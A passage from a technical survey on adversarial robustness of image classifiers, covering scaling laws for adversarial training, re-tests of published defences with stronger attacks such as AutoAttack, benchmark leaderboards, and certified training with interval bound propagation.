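| GloroNet, largest | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.2% | 68.1% |
| LOT, largest | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.5% | 69.1% |

The order reverses in both pairs. An earlier version of the work, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), reports that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the reversals may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of dropout's 2.3-point lead, which is larger than that variation. In these experiments, dropout appeared helpful with the original images alone but useless or slightly harmful with generated images.

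Outside data can also enter training indirectly. Prach and Lampert report that the best network of its type had 78.1% certified accuracy after training with a million generated images, which its designers had filtered with a model trained on 940 million other images. The problem is smaller on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, use no additional training data.

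### A grid of 320 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, varied data along with other choices on CIFAR-10:

- four sizes of WRN, from 36 to 266 million parameters
- ReLU or GELU activations
- plain adversarial training or TRADES
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps in training
- 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it
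- no synthetic data, or a million images from Gowal and colleagues

They trained one network for each combination of these choices, 320 in all. A regression fitted to 70% of the networks predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of the rest well. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. Results varied widely with the loss and with averaging when the training set had no synthetic data. Adding synthetic data made those choices matter less and model size matter more, so a gain from a new loss may shrink once the training set grows.

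The ranking applies only to this grid, because a feature's importance depends on the range of values tested, and a million images versus none is a large contrast. Every run with averaging also trained for four times as many epochs, so the regression cannot separate the two effects.

Debenedetti and colleagues then took the best network at each level of compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and fitted a power law:

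$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which turns 70% into 71.6%. Going from 70% to 90% would take about 10¹¹ times the compute, but this estimate is sensitive to rounding because the published exponent has only two decimals. If the true exponent is 0.015, the factor is about 10⁷, and if it is 0.005, about 10²². The data cover only two orders of magnitude, and the formula would eventually give accuracies above 100%.

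None of the 320 networks exceeded 60.14%. One network, trained with the recipe of Gowal and colleagues (the largest WRN, TRADES, ten attack steps, averaging and synthetic data), reached 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues had written their own training program and checked it against the published code, but could not find the cause. They conclude that some top methods are brittle, though this is the only failed reproduction they identify. An undetected difference between the two programs could also explain the gap. The gap of 3.7 points is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute under the power law.

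### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training is expensive even for small images: with ten attack steps and TRADES, each update costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training. They varied the number of parameters N from 6 to 316 million and the number of generated images D from 5 to 100 million, and nearly always showed each image only once. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65. With the fitted constants filled in, their main formula for the test loss is

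$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

A bigger network reduces the first term of the loss, and more images reduce the second. The third depends only on image quality, so adding images or enlarging the network cannot bring the loss below it. The linear function 1.2575 − 0.7496L converts the loss L into accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack.

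Their most robust network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million examples, some of them repeats. For this network, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a score about a point lower than this PGD test. The formula was therefore off by about a point for a network larger than any used to fit it. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%.

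The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues does much worse here. Bartoldson and colleagues' operation count implies that the WRN-94-16 took roughly 30 times as much compute as the largest runs in the grid of 320. For that increase, the power law predicts a rise in robust accuracy from 60% to about 62%, which is more than 11 points too low. The law describes how accuracy grows with compute for a fixed set of recipes and at most a million generated images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues had far more images of better quality.

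They also used compute more efficiently. Their WRN-82-8 had less than a third of the parameters of Wang and colleagues' network but reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher, with the same training budget. They attribute the gain to training a smaller network on more data. The network was also deeper and narrower, which helped at equal computation in other experiments, so the architecture may account for some of the gain.

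The predicted accuracy plateau near 90% assumes perfect generated images. With unlimited N and D, the formula gives 89.8% for images with an FID of 0, but only 84% for images from the best available generator. A second formula, fitted to more of the runs, puts the plateau for perfect images at 87%. The estimates differ more at a fixed compute budget. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three fitting methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%.

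Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. With that much compute, the main formula gives 89% accuracy for a network with about 3 trillion parameters, trained on some 45 trillion perfect images of ten kinds of object. The best network they trained used about 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by nearly nine orders of magnitude. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the estimate is good evidence that the present recipe won't match human performance.

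In 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10. Methods that adjust a finished network, such as MeanSparse, may add a little to it. Two years of slow progress fit the prediction of diminishing returns, but testing the predicted plateau would take much larger training runs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier on a diffusion model's internal representations, a change that the scaling formulas don't include. It reports consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy, including in tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million synthetic images.

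### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Robust accuracy could stay below 100% because some attacked images look like something else, even to people. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

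The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and some of these showed nothing recognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog.

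The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the correct label intact therefore seems to fail for about 7% of the test set. This is consistent with the measured gaps between classes, because an image can look like a dog without being close, pixel by pixel, to any dog in the dataset. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

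The close match between the human accuracy of 90.46% and the predicted plateau of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted plateau is 84% or 87% under other reasonable choices. The human figure also includes ordinary mistakes. The labellers got more than a tenth of these images wrong even without an attack, which accounts for roughly three of the 9.5 points lost. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The number of invalid images may also depend on the network, because an attack on a more robust network has to make changes that look meaningful to people.

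### Data and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy also rises with more data. Prach and Lampert trained networks with built-in guarantees on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by giving smaller subsets more epochs. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, reaching about 62% with all 50,000 images. More compute on the same images helped much less. With enough training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one performed about equally well, so this choice of architecture mattered less than the amount of data.

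The same kinds of network could reach almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the poor results. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% clean accuracy on what remained, while a certified one reached 9%, no better than chance. Much of what ordinary networks learn from is therefore variation small enough for an attacker to erase. A robust network has to learn from larger patterns, which apparently take more examples to learn.

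Generated images seem to improve certified accuracy much less than real ones. Adding a million of them makes the CIFAR-10 training set 21 times as large, which is 4.4 doublings. If each doubling added five points, as with real images, certified accuracy would rise from 62% to about 84%. In the experiments of Altstidl and colleagues, the largest LOT network gained 4.7 points, about as much as from one doubling of real images. Going beyond a million generated images brought almost no further improvement at any network size they tried, whereas longer training helped consistently. The gain was largest for networks with a wide gap between training and test accuracy. Without dropout, SortNet had a gap of 12.9 points and gained 4.3 points of certified accuracy, while with dropout the gap was 4.2 points and the gain 1.6. Prach and Lampert also found that the benefit of generated images fades unless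 the network grows, and suggest that lower image quality may be partly responsible.

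## Re-tests and surveys of published robust models

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper estimate, and many published figures have turned out to be far too high. A defence, meaning any method for making a network robust, can raise the measured accuracy by moving the decision boundary away from the pictures, or by making harmful changes harder to find without moving the boundary. The second kind of improvement lasts only until someone runs a better attack.

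### A vanishing gradient next to a close boundary

Take the linear classifier from the start, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01. It gives a picture a score s of 0.5, and an attacker with ε = 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96, which is enough to flip the label. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + eˢ). The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient is

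$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\;w$$

so the probability of the wrong label multiplies every entry. Now multiply the weights and the constant by 40 or 400. The same changes to the picture still flip the label, but the gradient shrinks:

| Multiplier | Score | Largest shift by the attacker | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 20 | 39 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400 | 200 | 386 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

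The usual single-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers much below 10⁻³⁸. In the last row, the computer stores the probability as zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

The middle row is less obvious because PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would be good enough if it were correct. But Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, showed that once the right label leads the others combined by about 16.6, standard programs round its part of the gradient to zero and keep the parts for the wrong labels. With a score of 9 for the right label and −9 for each of two wrong ones, they return a loss of exactly zero. The paper studied training, but an attack that uses the same code should also push the wrong scores up without pushing the right one down.

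Rescaling a model's scores before the attack is a check that takes little compute. Croce and Hein scaled down the scores of the CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy PGD had overstated, and found that nearly every entry of the original gradient had been zero. Sometimes the scores need to be scaled up instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies them by ten to get a stronger gradient from networks trained with a reweighted loss.

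### Twenty-two defences under stronger attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, collected other ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Some defences contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Others act at random, so the gradient from one run poorly predicts the gradient from the next. Still others chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

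Thermometer encoding, an example of the missing slope, replaces each colour value with a row of bits, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the bits unchanged, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had called an attack covering many more of the random choices "computationally impossible".

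Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to a white-box attacker, and none had certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Only the other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, while the other method's claimed accuracy was about 15% at half that limit.

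By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. This didn't solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, and none kept its claimed accuracy. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Some results from the two re-tests, all for ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255:

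| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |

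Two of these defences made adversarial training worse. Adversarial training alone gives around 50% here, and adding thermometer encoding lowered that by about 20 points, although the original paper had reported a gain of 30. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding itself hindered, so it never learned to resist an effective one. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues found a usable attack direction by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture.

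One of the thirteen defences changed only the training loss. Its network turns a picture into a list of features and chooses the class whose fixed centre is nearest. The largest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, the same gap as in the last row of the softmax example. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, so saturation wasn't the only problem. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and moved the features directly toward each class centre, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

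The published results for the error-correcting defence should have raised suspicion even without a new attack. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and presented the accuracy curve as evidence of genuine robustness. At that ε, an attacker can make every picture the same grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of a failing attack:

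- Accuracy stays above chance when the attacker may make unlimited changes.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient steps miss.
- A larger ε doesn't lower accuracy.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences obscure gradients without showing these signs.

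### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and readers can't easily tell whether a tester tried hard enough. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- **PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size.** The first steps have size 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then restarts from the best picture so far.
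- **The same PGD on a margin-based loss**, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB**, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

A margin-based loss compares the scores directly, without the softmax. The simplest one is the best wrong score minus the right score, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It doesn't saturate, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

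$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the right label scores 9 and the other two score 7 and 5, the formula gives −(9 − 7)/(9 − 5) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 still gives −0.5, although cross-entropy would have no gradient left. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets one wrong class at a time.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. The margin-based attack was the most dependable of the four, always less than 12 points behind the best attack on a network. Cross-entropy PGD was up to 89 points behind. On one CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy PGD left 89.48% accuracy, while the margin-based attack left 0.00%. Square Attack was usually the strongest on MNIST, which is a good reason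 to run several kinds of attack.

The re-test also changed the order of the methods. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a published 68.7% to 36.45%, while the much older network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points and finished at 44.04%. The newer network was therefore almost eight points worse, although the published figures had put it more than 20 points ahead.

### What a fixed test misses

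Margin losses can fail too. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes networks in which one of the two scores in the margin has a much larger gradient than the other, so the attack moves in a poor direction. On several defences, raising only the wrong class's score worked better than attacking the full margin.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the k-winners-take-all defense illustrates why. One such network had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a similar network's accuracy to almost zero by averaging gradients. AutoAttack therefore showed that the reported figure was too high, but still overstated the network's robustness.

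The estimates for ordinary adversarial training look much more settled. Many groups have attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and in 2021 the best two attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAttack was also strong enough to expose the hidden loss of robustness from weakening the training attack. Researchers may still tune new defences to AutoAttack itself, and this risk is one reason Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

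### Canaries planted during training

Robust accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how weak a network is at its weakest points. A proposal from November 2026, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looks for such points by planting canaries, which are training pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference network with the defence, and find the runner-up label for each training picture.
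2. Estimate how small the true label's lead m over the runner-up can become under attack, using the linear approximation m − ε‖∇m‖₁. Give the 1% of pictures with the lowest values (500 on CIFAR-10) their runner-up label.
3. Train a new network on the altered data.
4. Take the canaries for which the network learned the wrong label, and use twenty-step PGD to search for an allowed change that brings back the true one.

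The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attacks | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

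The paper goes too far in treating the gap between the last column and ordinary attack success as evidence of failures that standard tests miss, because the two columns describe different kinds of points. An ordinary attack moves a correctly classified test picture to a wrong label. Recovering a canary moves a mislabelled training picture back to its true label, which the network probably gives to most similar pictures anyway.

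The paper's control experiment supports this objection. With randomly chosen pictures and random wrong labels, the TRADES network had a recovery rate of 52.3%, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 38.8%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the mislabelling itself, and less from choosing vulnerable pictures.

Differences between the defences are also hard to interpret. The three networks were trained with different weight decays, learning rates and training lengths, and every experiment used one fixed seed. For MART, the recovery rate was 88.6% with 1% canaries, 69.7% with 3% and 77.0% with 5%, so a gap of 20 points between two defences may not be meaningful.

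The audit also included two certified defences, randomized smoothing and CROWN-IBP. It found no change within a certified distance that restored a canary's true label, so it didn't contradict any certificate. The certified distances were much shorter for canaries than for ordinary pictures. With randomized smoothing, they averaged 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary pictures. One would also expect shorter distances for mislabelled pictures near a boundary.

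### Admission and ranking on RobustBench

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues make a fixed test more trustworthy by admitting only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that hinder attacks without adding robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could also exclude a good defence, and they plan to relax them if reliable tests appear.

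An entry also needs a public paper and the trained network, which the organizers test independently. They may temporarily list a network using its designers' own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified. The ranking uses accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε, and the leaderboard also shows any lower figure from another attack. If accuracy under Square Attack is more than 0.2 points lower than under the gradient-based attacks, the program warns that the result may be unreliable. A high rank is weak evidence of robustness outside the tested threat model.

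*VanillaBench* gives the leaders as of July 2026:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, a vision transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, which adjusts networks after training. The CIFAR-10 leader under ℓ∞ attacks is 1.6 points ahead of the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the same architecture. The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may well lag behind the best current methods.

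### The price in clean accuracy depends on the baseline

RobustBench shows how accurate a robust network is on clean pictures, but not how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for all 186 robust models on the four leaderboards. It takes the best and median ordinary models from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results. It also matches each robust model to an ordinary one with the same or a related architecture. The average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points, are:

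| Leaderboard | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The apparent loss of accuracy from robustness depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, the leading robust network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary model but only 3.8 points less accurate than the median one. The first gap matters to someone choosing between the best available classifiers, but it is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary model, CoCa, has a different architecture and learned from a huge collection of captioned images. *VanillaBench* still uses CoCa's 91.0%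 as the reference after filtering out models with extra data, so the filter evidently missed it.

Matching by architecture is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches are only to a related network. *VanillaBench* compares the WRN-70-16 with the shallower and narrower WRN-40-8, which has a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.34%. This substitution makes the leader under ℓ2 attacks look slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. An ordinary WRN-70-16 would probably exceed 95.34%, since even the smaller WRN-28-10 reaches 96.0%.

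The CIFAR-100 figures appear to contain a mistake. *VanillaBench* lists the leading network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below the ordinary network it is matched with. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average loss of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore safer to use than the 17.5 points for all matches.

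Even comparisons between models with exactly the same architecture mix different training recipes. The ordinary accuracies come from original papers and public code collections, and for ImageNet *VanillaBench* chose weights from an older recipe over improved ones. A better recipe would raise the baseline and therefore the apparent accuracy loss. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks use extra data, which makes the apparent loss smaller. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks, the accuracy loss was 12.6 points, well above the survey's architecture-matched average of 7.6.

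A survey also can't separate the causes of a difference between models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the average for all 98. This is probably because the top models are larger and trained on more data, which raises both clean and robust accuracy, and not because robustness improves clean accuracy. Adversarial training probably still lowers clean accuracy when everything else stays the same.

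## Certified training by interval bounds

Failed attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, and verifiers can almost never prove it for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used PGD to train a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

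Certified training, which in its basic form lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, aims for networks that a verifier can handle. Most current methods for ℓ∞ changes compute the bound with interval bound propagation, or IBP. (Other certificates limit how fast the network's output can change, or average its answers over random noise.)

### Pushing an interval through a layer

IBP replaces each input value with the interval of values that the attacker can give it, and works out an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

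$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends separately, so an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 becomes one from 0 to 0.5.

Take two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, with ε = 0.1, and a layer of two neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads the other by h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. IBP then proceeds as follows:

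1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The lead is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The lower limit is negative, so IBP can't certify this input, even though the input is safe. The x₁ terms cancel in h₁ − h₂, which leaves 2x₂ − 0.1, and this is always between 0.1 and 0.5. The interval from IBP is twice as wide as it should be because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.6. The interval for each neuron is exact, but IBP ignores the fact that both neurons depend on x₁. In a deep network this error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

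CROWN-IBP reduces the error at the last step. It uses IBP for the hidden layers, but writes the final lead as a linear expression and traces it back to the inputs. In the example, this gives 2x₂ − 0.1 and the exact lower limit of 0.1. The result is exact only because both neurons stay positive. If a neuron's interval contains zero, CROWN-IBP has to bound the ReLU between straight lines, which adds error.

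### From bounds to a training loss

The verified loss is the usual cross-entropy, calculated from the worst leads that the bounds allow. If m_j is the lower limit on the right class's lead over class j,

$$L_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

In the example, IBP gives a loss of log(1 + e^0.1) = 0.744, while the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.1) = 0.644. Training on the verified loss therefore penalizes the network for an attack that doesn't exist. Two newer methods reduce this penalty by using PGD again.

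SABR applies IBP to a smaller box. It runs an attack, then places a box of half-width λε around the result, shifting it if necessary to keep it within the allowed changes. In the example, the attack lowers x₂ to 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the box has a half-width of 0.04, so its centre moves to x₂ = 0.14. IBP on this box gives a lead of at least 0.02.

MTL-IBP mixes two losses directly:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

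where L_adv is the loss on the attacked input. The losses for the example are:

| Loss | Lead used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the clean input | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| SABR, λ = 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.683 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.694 |
| IBP | −0.10 | 0.744 |

Mao and colleagues searched values of α from 0.01 to 0.05 for small attack limits and from 0.4 to 0.6 for large ones, so at small limits MTL-IBP is adversarial training with a small weight on the IBP loss.

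The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can fall below the true worst-case loss. The final certificate is still valid, rounding errors aside, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute. If they fail, it uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, treats the two signs as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every split.

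On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues obtained these accuracies on clean pictures, under attack and with proof:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
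| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

For the IBP networks, the proofs cover almost all the images on which the attack fails. But IBP training lowers clean accuracy, which at 8/255 is 30 points below that of the PGD network.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

IBP gives very loose bounds on ordinary networks, so one would expect tighter bounds to work better in training. Usually they work worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five kinds of bound, using each one both for training and for the final proofs. They measured tightness on a single ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. The certified accuracies below are for convolutional networks at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255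 on CIFAR-10:

| Bounds | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, throughout training | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | out of memory |

The cause must lie in the optimization. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so its best possible network has at least as high a certified accuracy as IBP's, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds other than tightness.

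One is whether the bound changes continuously with the network's weights. Consider a neuron ReLU(x + w), where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a parameter near zero. The neuron's true minimum is 0. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by zero when w is negative and by the line x + w when w is positive. As w rises past zero, the lower bound therefore jumps from 0 to about −1. A gradient calculated just before the jump doesn't reflect it, so a small update can make the bound much worse.

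The other is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while those of DeepZ and CROWN follow ratios of polynomials, which can have many local optima. For three linear layers of 100 units, the upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000, though the actual curves may be much simpler.

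Discontinuity and sensitivity can explain why the other bounds do worse than IBP, but not how those bounds rank against each other. CROWN-IBP's bounds are both discontinuous and sensitive, yet in all six tests on four datasets they did better than DeepZ, which is only sensitive, and in four of the six they did better than hBox, which is only discontinuous.

A more controlled experiment supports the idea that continuity matters. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU, smoothly in one version and with jumps in others. The versions with jumps were provably tighter than the smooth one. At one level of widening, certified accuracy on MNIST averaged 80.0% over four seeds for the smooth version and 57.0% for the version with the most jumps. With only a few jumps the average was 81.8%, so discontinuity seems to be harmful only when it is frequent. They also tried to repair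 the tighter bounds, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

IBP's looseness also matters less than the table suggests, because training changes the network in ways that tighten the bounds. The two-neuron network could compute the same lead with neurons that ignore x₁, and IBP would then be exact. But requiring weights that keep the intervals accurate restricts the network strongly, which helps to explain the low clean accuracy of IBP networks. SABR and MTL-IBP relax that restriction, which improves both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255.

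### How tuning changed the ranking

The original papers reported steady progress from IBP to MTL-IBP. But they took the older methods' results from earlier publications, which used other training schedules and verifiers, and they often reported the best of three seeds. Because settings can matter as much here as in adversarial training, Mao and colleagues built a common library, CTBench, and used it to tune every method with the same architecture and verifier.

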